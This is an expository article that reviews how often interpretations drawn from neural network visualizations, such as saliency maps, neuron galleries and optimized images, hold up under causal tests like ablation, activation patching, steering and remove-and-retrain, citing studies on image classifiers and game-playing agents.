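# How often interpretations drawn from neural network visualizations survive causal tests

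## From a picture to a claim that can be tested

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, not a programmer, determines those steps by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Training produces no explanation of what the finished weights do, so interpretability researchers try to supply one. They often start with visualizations, which display a network's internals or its sensitivity to parts of the input. From a heatmap over an X-ray, a gallery of the images that strongly activate one neuron, or a diagram of connected parts, they form a hypothesis about how the network works. Because the hypothesis may be wrong, they test it by changing something in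 the network or its data and checking whether the predicted effect occurs.

### Units, layers and the pictures people make of them

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. In many networks it passes on zero whenever the sum is negative, so researchers say that a unit fires or stays silent. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes the usual pattern in AlexNet, a classic image network, where the first layers detect simple features such as edges and deeper layers combine these to recognize objects.

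A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one axis per unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on the technique of that name, describes both single neurons and combinations of neurons as directions in this space, with single neurons along the axes and combinations between them. A network may well store a property along a direction between the axes rather than in any one unit. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

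Visualizations differ in what they depict. A saliency map colours the parts of a single input that a scoring method rates as important to the output. Top-activating examples are the real inputs that activate one unit most strongly. Feature visualization instead generates an image for the unit, starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the activation. An attention map shows how strongly an attention head links each position in a text to the others. For large language models, researchers often label directions rather than units, and use a dashboard to display the texts that activate each direction. Circuit diagrams and attribution graphs show parts of a network as boxes and the influences between them as arrows.

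Even before any experiment, one picture can overturn the interpretation of another. In *Feature Visualization*, the synthetic image for one unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the optimization had to produce several dissimilar images, some had no eyes and one had edges curving the other way, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture rather than dog heads. Real photographs broadly supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

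### Tests that change something

The case for intervening comes from the philosophy of science. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, adopt James Woodward's criterion that X directly causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable stays fixed. Watching a unit fire on photographs of wheels does not show that the unit causes the label "wheel", since the network may reach that label by another route. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, make a matching distinction between two properties, either of which an explanation can have without the other. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it matches what the model computes and so predicts what interventions will do.

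Most causal tests assess whether a part of the network is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone.

**Ablation** tests whether a component is necessary by removing its contribution and measuring how far performance falls. Later layers still take a value from that component as input, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement. If A(x) is the component's value on input x, zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0, mean ablation uses the average of A over many inputs, and resample ablation uses A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random.

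The choice of replacement affects how much damage an ablation appears to do. A replacement deletes information about x, as intended, but it can also feed later layers false or incoherent information, an effect that Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call spoofing. They searched for the constant that did the least damage to GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences that require it to supply the right one of two names. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of what the usual methods measured on this task was therefore spoofing. In small image classifiers, however, ablating to zero did significantly less damage than ablating to the mean, according to *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018).

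Removing almost anything from a network does some harm, so an ablation also needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the removal of a circuit, meaning a subset of components said to carry out a task, with the removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types. Their measure is

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

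If the model scores 80% intact, 72% without the random set and 40% without the circuit, the necessity is (72 − 40)/80, or 0.4. A value near zero means that the circuit matters no more than the random set.

**Activation patching** copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved Louvre value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, patching filters out components that register only that the sentence is in English or concerns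 a location, while ablation does not.

The direction of copying determines what the test shows. The prompt that elicits the behaviour is called clean, and the altered one corrupted. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can disagree. If a component C fires only when A and B both do, restoring A alone achieves nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If C fires when either A or B does, restoring A alone works, but corrupting A alone changes nothing. A null result in one direction is therefore not enough to rule out a component's involvement.

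Calling a component "sufficient" is also a weaker claim here than it sounds. A component patched late in the network carries the results of all the clean processing upstream, and it still relies on everything downstream. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that researchers often describe a successful patch as having found "the" mechanism, when some other set of components might have shifted the output equally well.

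**Steering** adds a direction v, scaled by a number α, to a model's activations and records how the behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a consistent change in the target behaviour as evidence that the representation causally influences it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautiously says that ablation suggests necessity on a distribution of inputs and steering suggests sufficiency in a context. A large enough α may change the output even if the model never uses that direction in ordinary operation. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) therefore separates control of a behaviour from sufficiency and use, and tests sufficiency and use only at values that the feature takes on natural inputs.

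**Controlled data experiments** vary one factor in the data while holding the rest fixed, and either leave the network's internals alone or retrain it. They can separate two cues that always occur together. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training text contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that drives the choice of a masculine word could be tracking "doctor" or "male", and distinguishing the two requires sentences about female doctors or about men who are not doctors. Such an experiment can show that a cue is enough to trigger a response, or that the response fails without it, but it does not locate the responsible part of the network.

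### One unit, four claims

The images that most strongly activate unit 3b:379 in InceptionV1, an image classifier, are full of curves at a particular orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied this unit and its neighbours at length in *Curve Detectors* (2020). Someone looking at the images might conclude any of the following, and each claim needs a different experiment to test it.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
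|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to curves | Draw artificial curves, varying orientation, radius and colour one at a time | Silence on curves that share nothing else with the top images |
| It responds only to curves | Present other shapes, and sample real images from the whole range of activations | Strong responses to something that is not a curve |
| The network needs it | Ablate the unit and, as a control, random units from the same layer | Accuracy falls no further than in the control |
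| The network uses it to recognize round objects | Ablate it and compare the loss on round objects with the loss on others | Equal loss on both, or none |

The gallery alone cannot establish even that the unit responds to curves. Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are clocks, so it could also be a clock detector. Artificial curves help separate the two explanations, because plain drawings with no clock in them raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on real images when their orientation and curvature were right.

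The evidence that the unit responds only to curves was more mixed. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations went with curves but were rare, and the weak ones that make up most of the unit's activity came from a mixture of images. When activations were weighted by size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output. Drawn angles excited it weakly, as did straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues regard the near-curves as a natural extension of curve detection and attribute much of the remainder to labelling errors, since closer inspection turned up faint curves that the labeller had missed. That reading is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker claim that the unit responds mainly to curves and things like them.

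The other two claims concern what happens after the unit fires. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that such units detect curves. One is that feature visualization establishes a causal link, because everything in the synthetic image is there to make the unit fire. This shows that the image affects the unit, but not that the unit affects the network's answer. Another argument is more relevant to the two claims because it shows that later units, which respond to circles and spirals, take input from the curve units through the kind of weights one would expect. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the group built artificial curve neurons by hand and found that they approximated the natural ones on drawn curves. None of this evidence comes from removing 3b:379 from the trained network and counting the mistakes on wheels and plates. Such an experiment would need care,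 because the layer has ten curve units that together cover the range of orientations. Removing one might have no noticeable effect even if the network depends on them as a whole.

### Why a vivid picture is weak evidence

It is easy to go from "this unit's top images are curves" to "the network uses this unit to detect round things". One reason, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, is that an evocative graphic produces a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it faithfully represents its subject. That feeling is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and they advise readers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it seems. Inspection by eye makes the problem worse, because researchers can pick flattering examples and see in them what they already believe. With single units, viewers are also prone to make three assumptions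 that the picture doesn't support: that the image is typical of what the unit responds to, that the unit handles a well-defined share of the task, and that the unit is representative of the network.

An example from Ferenc Huszár shows how the assumption that an optimal image is typical of what a neuron responds to can fail. For a neuron that responds to random static, the "optimal" image may be a flat grey square, because grey is the centre of the distribution the static comes from. But in a space of many dimensions, almost no samples lie near the centre. With 10,000 independent pixels of unit variance, a typical sample lies about √10,000, or 100, units away. The optimal image therefore looks unlike anything the neuron ordinarily responds to.

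Cammarata and colleagues took a sunnier view in the same year. They report that they understood the basics of curve neurons at first glance and that months of further work mostly deepened the story. This is a fair point about curves. But they chose curves partly because artificial ones are easy to generate, and because the units sit only a few layers from the input, so the case says little about how often first glances are right elsewhere. Leavitt and Morcos, for their part, have no wish to abolish intuition. They want it to end in a hypothesis that could fail, and they grade four versions of one idea:

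- *Very weak:* feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function. "Foundation" is too vague for any result to contradict.
- *Weak:* if selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. This could be false, but finding some shows little, especially with no baseline for how many would turn up by chance.
- *Average:* if selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. Here the hypothesis names a causal role and an experiment.
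- *Strong:* ablating neurons selective for, say, curves should lower accuracy on images containing curves, such as round objects, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, zeroing a curve direction of that kind should do more damage than ablating the single units.

The main advantage of the strong version is that it includes a rival hypothesis, so one pair of experiments can favour either side. Leavitt and Morcos also credit it with separating necessity from sufficiency, but this seems too generous. Both experiments remove something, and they acknowledge that ablating single neurons cannot address sufficiency. Testing sufficiency would require a restoring patch or a steering experiment. Six years later, Lee and colleagues applied the same standard and judged that causal and mechanistic studies do better than heatmaps but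 still tend to offer hypotheses that are only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

### Four outcomes, and claims without one

Causal tests of a claim's prediction can leave the claim *confirmed* if the prediction held, *revised* if it held only after someone narrowed or changed the claim, *refuted* if it failed, or *contested* if competent tests disagree. Each verdict applies only to the interventions and inputs that the experimenters tried. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes this point about necessity and sufficiency, noting that a component the model uses can look dispensable under ablation if another pathway duplicates its work.

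Each verdict applies to a specific claim about a specific network, not to a method or a paper. Feature visualization can suggest a true claim about one unit and a false one about the next, and claims in the same article can get different verdicts. For 3b:379, the claim that it responds to curves is confirmed, and the claim that it responds only to curves is revised. The seven arguments neither confirm nor refute the claims that the network needs the unit or uses it to recognize round objects, so those claims are untested. Untested claims form a separate category because counting them as survivors would make visualizations look more reliable than the evidence shows, and counting them as failures would be just as arbitrary.

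## Heatmaps and the claim that the highlighted region matters

A saliency map describes a network's decision about a single photograph, X-ray or game screen, whereas the gallery for a curve detector describes one part of a network across many inputs. People usually conclude from a saliency map that the network used the highlighted region. Images are easy to alter, so researchers have tested this conclusion in several ways. Their tests do not all measure the same thing, which explains much of the disagreement about heatmaps.

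### From a derivative to a heatmap

Suppose a classifier gives an image x a score S(x) for the class "bird". Gradient saliency assigns to pixel i the value

|∂S(x)/∂xᵢ|,

the size of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel. A large value means that the score would change quickly if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker while all the others stayed the same. For a linear model S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ the gradient is simply (w₁, w₂), so the map is a picture of the weights. In a deep network it varies from image to image.

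Perturbation saliency uses larger changes to the image. The experimenter blurs or covers a small patch, runs the network again, records how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image.

Both procedures intervene on the input, so they measure a causal effect, but a narrow one. One measures how the score responds to a tiny change in the input, and the other how it responds to a grey square covering part of the image. "The network recognized the bird by its beak" is a much broader claim, and it may not match either measurement. Where the evidence for a bird is already overwhelming, the score may have levelled off, and then even a decisive region has a gradient near zero. A grey square, like a badly chosen replacement value in an ablation, may change the output by itself, regardless of what it covers.

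Several methods modify the raw gradient. Gradient-times-input multiplies it by the pixel values. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the layers, which produces crisp outlines. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. GradCAM works from the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters at every position) and produces a coarse blob. Guided GradCAM multiplies that blob by the Guided Backpropagation map.

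### Scrambling the network

A map that explains a trained network should at least change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down until all were random, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomized single layers one at a time, leaving the others intact. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

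Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the group randomized. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after the group had randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values, which distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, lost their correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A viewer who looked only at the brightness of each pixel would have seen much the same bird throughout.

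The group compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no training or network. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for Guided Backpropagation. A toy network suggests why. It applies one 3×3 filter at every position, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active positions. In a uniform patch of sky, every neighbourhood has the same pattern of activity, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge both the pattern and the gradient change. This happens even if the filter is random. A map that traces a bird's edges highlights the bird, so it can easily be mistaken for an explanation of the label "bird".

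In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images had confounded the experiment. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so an untrained network that responds to any ink will highlight it, and a trained network should too. Similar maps therefore don't necessarily indicate a flaw in the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, a digit appeared with a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. In another, two photographs appeared together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these tasks, and its maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network.

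The general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network is therefore false, though it holds for the images that Adebayo and colleagues used. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a map independent of the model is useless for debugging. They worry that on fair tasks, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both pass, so the test no longer helps anyone choose between them.

A second objection is that methods score higher on the randomization tests when their maps are dissimilar, which favors noise. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that uncorrelated noise scores extremely well under SSIM, a common measure of visual similarity, so a method that returned only noise would easily pass. Gradients in deep networks have statistics similar to those of noise, which may be part of why they pass.

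Binder and colleagues add that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no classifier built on them can, and the lake must be blank in a faithful map both before and after scrambling. When they instead covered parts of images with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the score backwards through the network, both predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did. Most of these researchers had a stake in the question because they had helped develop LRP, which does poorly on the randomization test, but this does not affect the theorem about noise.

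Researchers still use the randomization test but give it less weight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient for a method to count as explanatory. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still randomizes the layers but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as a complementary diagnostic, and one of the paper's own methods produced nearly identical maps (a similarity of about 0.99) after the network's last three layers were randomized.

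### Removing what the map highlights

Randomization can expose a map that does not depend on the network, but a map that passes may still highlight the wrong pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed that deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring the drop in accuracy can be a badly misleading check. The researchers' classifier scored 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the first network had failed largely because the damaged images were unlike anything in its training data.

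The remove-and-retrain benchmark, or ROAR, uses each saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains five networks from scratch on the result. A better ranking should make accuracy fall more steeply. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking and no better than an edge filter across three sets of photographs. Applying SmoothGrad, which averages noisy maps, did not improve the rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than a random ranking.

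ROAR cannot quite show that the original network ignored the pixels that gradients highlight, because it measures the accuracy of a different, retrained network. Suppose that a bird's beak and wing each suffice to identify its species, and that the original network relied on the beak. If every beak is deleted, the new network can learn to use the wing, so accuracy holds up even though the map correctly highlighted the beak. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundancy. They remove larger and larger fractions of the pixels so that accuracy will eventually drop sharply, once every copy of the information is gone. ROAR directly tests whether a ranking finds the pixels that carry information about the label.

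Good ROAR scores can also partly reflect the shape of the deleted region. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting 90% of a bird photograph, both of which chose the pixels without using a network. Retrained networks scored 62% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 5% when they formed a single random rectangle, so compact holes destroy more information than scattered ones. Blurring a saliency map makes its holes more compact and cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' lead may come from the shape of the holes. Hole shape does not explain the poor result for plain gradients, however, because they lost to random pixels, which are about as scattered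 as a mask can be.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Much of the practical case for heatmaps is that they might reveal shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but have no proper connection with the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. Before looking at any heatmaps, they established whether each network relied on the shortcut by adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes. They called a network "spurious" if this switched its answer to the class trained with that signal more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it did so less than 10% of the time.

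They then measured similarity between maps with SSIM, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. On tagged hand X-rays, the spurious network's plain gradient maps scored 0.65 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so someone who already suspected the tag could have seen it highlighted. But maps from a normal network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.56 against the same ideal, so the tag was highlighted almost as much when it made no difference. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

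The realistic case is harder, since a user who does not suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On such images, gradient maps from the spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps fail to indicate the shortcut. But 0.37 is weak similarity on their own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. The better reason for their conclusion is that the user has only one network and so has no second set of maps for comparison.

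They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For spurious classifiers, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only predictions. It was 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned to look for a shortcut. It fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and had TCAV, a tool that estimates how far a prediction depends on a concept the user names. The heatmaps seem to have made people more cautious without leading them to reject a bad model.

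The subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents the opposing view that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. The paper proposes a way to compare every type of explanation tool on that task. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) places its heatmaps on the training images that most harmed a prediction instead of on the test image, so a planted patch can show up even if the test image lacks it.

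### What heatmaps led people to say about game-playing agents

Claims about game-playing agents go further beyond what the heatmap shows. These agents learn by trial and reward which action to take on each screen, and a heatmap of a few screens can suggest an entire strategy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. All 46 claims treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Three claims had further experimental evidence. For one of them, that evidence was more saliency maps from more runs of the game. The other two had been tested by changing what was on the screen.

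Researchers checked only 3 of the 46 claims, which does not show how many of the other 43 would have survived a test. Some would be hard to disprove. One said that the agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against that. Atrey and colleagues recommend that such claims take a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a particular representation, which results in a particular behaviour.

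They then tested three hypotheses of their own, which they had formed by watching heatmaps of agents playing two Atari games. They made the heatmaps by three methods: gradients, blurring, and masking whole objects. To test the hypotheses, they used ToyBox, a reimplementation of the games that lets an experimenter set the position of a brick or an enemy. The game then draws the new screen by its ordinary rules, whereas blurring a patch produces a screen that no state of the game would generate.

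In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall that lets the ball reach the top layers, and heatmaps highlight the area around it. This led to a popular claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if this were true, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Shifting the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern, so the highlighting evidently depended on the tunnel's position.

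They take this as evidence that the agent does not aim at tunnels in general. That goes a little further than the experiment, which measured the heatmap and not the path of the ball. An agent might still aim at a relocated tunnel even if the heatmap did not highlight it.

In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the agent has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The heatmaps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the agent's own figure. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to keep its place in a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000.

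All four changes altered the agent's rewards by differing amounts, typically because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score varied over time in nearly the same way as in normal play. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one correlation was statistically significant.

This result partly supports the heatmap. The map highlighted the score, and changing the score hurt play, so the highlighted region did matter in the most basic sense, although some of the harm may have come from the oddness of a score that runs backwards or jumps about. But the map didn't show why the score mattered. It looked much the same whether the agent was coping or dying, and it didn't indicate whether the score served as a place-marker or did something else.

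*Enemy distance.* The enemies in Amidar seemed brighter when they were near the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognize close enemies and avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, Atrey and colleagues found little relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness, although for one of the five enemies the correlation was −0.275, in the expected direction and with a p-value near 10⁻¹⁸. When they moved the enemies nearer or farther themselves, that correlation shrank to −0.028, and no enemy showed a significant effect. They present the case as one that observation alone could settle, but for at least this enemy the intervention was necessary.

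Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be used to explore an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it on their own. Researchers have been slow to change their practice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works under saliency maps and still refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of how the maps are used. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers in a typical study make maps for one agent in a handful of situations and interpret them by eye.

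### A bad method can suggest a true claim

Even when a heatmap highlights a watermark that the classifier does rely on, the map is evidence of that reliance only if it wouldn't have highlighted the watermark had the classifier ignored it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with photographs of cats and dogs. For one group of networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For a second group, they put it on half of each, so that it carried no information. A third group trained without watermarks.

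The first group did rely on the watermark. Its score on a standard measure of classification, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. The heatmaps hardly reflected this reliance. Clark and colleagues measured how bright the watermarked area was relative to the whole image, using five methods that included Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this relative brightness, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%. The watermark stood out even in maps from networks trained without watermarks.

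Their experiment bears on a well-known success story, in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark and so seemed to show that a horse classifier was using it as a shortcut. If LRP highlights watermarks in general, the highlighting was poor evidence of the shortcut, even though the shortcut may have been real. However, Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the values before comparing maps, and in the randomization tests the signs distinguished trained from scrambled networks for Integrated Gradients.

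They also did not test GradCAM or plain gradients, the two methods that had passed those tests, and the evidence for these is more favorable. In an exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), one network learned to rely on a marker in the corner of the image. On marked images, the brightest point of its map fell inside the marker 96% of the time with plain gradients and 100% with GradCAM. A network trained without the marker rarely produced a peak there with either method. On unmarked images, the first network's map still peaked in the empty corner 92% of the time with GradCAM and 56% with gradients, so a map can sometimes reveal a shortcut even when the marker is absent. However, a marker that is always in the same place is about the easiest case, and a person still has to work out why the corner is bright.

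Whether an explanation passes can depend on the choice of test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three standard criteria can rank the same two explanations of one decision in opposite orders. One criterion keeps only the highlighted features and checks that the model's score stays high; another deletes them and checks that the score falls. If either of two words is enough for a model to rate a review positive, highlighting only one of them passes the first check but fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criterion should depend on what the explanation is meant to show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise lists measuring one quantity and making a claim about another as one of the ways interpretability fails.

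The claims in this area come out as follows.

| Claim | About | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation maps do not depend on the network | Method | Revised: true for some single-object images, false when several objects compete |
| Pixels that plain gradients rank highest carry more label information than random pixels | Method | Refuted by remove-and-retrain |
| A bright, visible shortcut is one the network relies on | Method | Contested: false alarms for a hospital tag and for watermarks, few for a fixed corner marker |
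| Heatmaps alert users to shortcuts they do not suspect | Method | Contested, with the one user study against it |
| Clark and colleagues' first group of networks relies on the watermark | Network | Confirmed, by changing the data |
| The glow in Breakout follows the tunnel | Agent | Refuted |
| The agent aims at tunnels wherever they are | Agent | Untested in its play |
| The displayed score affects play in Amidar | Agent | Confirmed |
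| The agent uses the score to follow a learned route | Agent | Unresolved: play suffered, but for reasons the test does not separate |
| Enemies in Amidar are brighter because they are near | Agent | Refuted |

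## Pictures of single neurons: what they respond to and whether they matter

People treat a picture of a neuron as a description of how it behaves on every input. They tend to conclude that the neuron responds to whatever the picture shows and that the network depends on the neuron to process such things. Either conclusion can be true without the other, and a network might even depend heavily on a neuron whose picture shows nothing recognizable.

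### What people learn from an optimized image

Feature visualization adjusts the pixels of an image in much the same way as training adjusts weights. If a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, each step moves the pixels along the gradient of a(x):

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. After many steps, the image usually activates the unit far more strongly than any photograph does. In convolutional networks, researchers often treat a whole channel (one filter applied at every position) as the unit, and the program then maximizes the channel's average activation. Left to itself, the procedure tends to produce something close to patterned static, so researchers add regularization, which favours smoother or more natural images. Some of what a viewer recognizes may therefore come from the regularization.

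One argument for preferring optimized images to photographs is that they should contain only what raises a unit's activation. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs of dogs cannot show whether a unit responds to the eyes or the face. If the argument is right, someone who has studied a unit's optimized image should be able to predict how the unit will react when part of a photograph is removed.

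Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on 323 people recruited online. In each trial, a participant saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1, each with a plain square hiding a different region. One square was where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. The participant had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Most participants also had nine reference images for the unit. Depending on the group, these were optimized images, the unit's top photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. One group had none.

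Random guessing would score 50%. People without reference images scored 60%, people with optimized images scored 67%, and the other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. Two simple rules that ignore the unit, keeping the main object visible and covering the patch with less contrast, each scored about 63%. The two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the public, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

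The optimized images helped by only 7 points, and photographs helped just as much, so the optimized images did not show the advantage they were supposed to have from isolating the cause. In an earlier study by the same group, where people chose which of two whole images activated a unit more, photographs had been more informative than optimized images.

The task is limited because a square of fixed size may cover only half of the relevant feature, and every photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range. People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but little better than chance on many others. A low score could mean that the picture was uninformative, that the photograph was hard, or that the viewer misread a good picture. However, anyone who relies on such pictures in practice faces all three problems.

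### Fooling the optimizer

Optimized images look nothing like photographs, and a network could in principle process the two differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that do. Suppose F is the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to donuts. The researchers trained a small detector E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for anything that appears during feature visualization, from the initial noise to the finished image. With a large constant k, their circuit amounts to

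B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C.

When the input is a photograph, E is 1, which forces B to zero, so A equals F. During visualization, E is 0, which forces C to zero, so A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, while its optimized image shows a donut. The same method could make the optimized image show an unrelated picture, such as the Mona Lisa. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

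A second trick needs no detector. It adds a term to each unit that stays at zero within the range of activations that natural images produce. Optimized images push units well above that range, where the added term dominates the unit's activation. In one layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, the optimized images for all 512 units were nearly identical after this change, and the model's accuracy did not change.

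Ordinary training is not expected to build a donut decoy, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for a milder version of the problem in an unmodified InceptionV1. They used its last layer, where each unit corresponds to one known class. They generated the optimized image for a class, ran it through the network, and compared the activity in each layer with the activity that real photographs of the class produce. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimized images scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, which means the activity from an optimized cat image was about as similar to the activity from cat photographs as the activity from a pizza photograph is. Similarity rose only in the last third.

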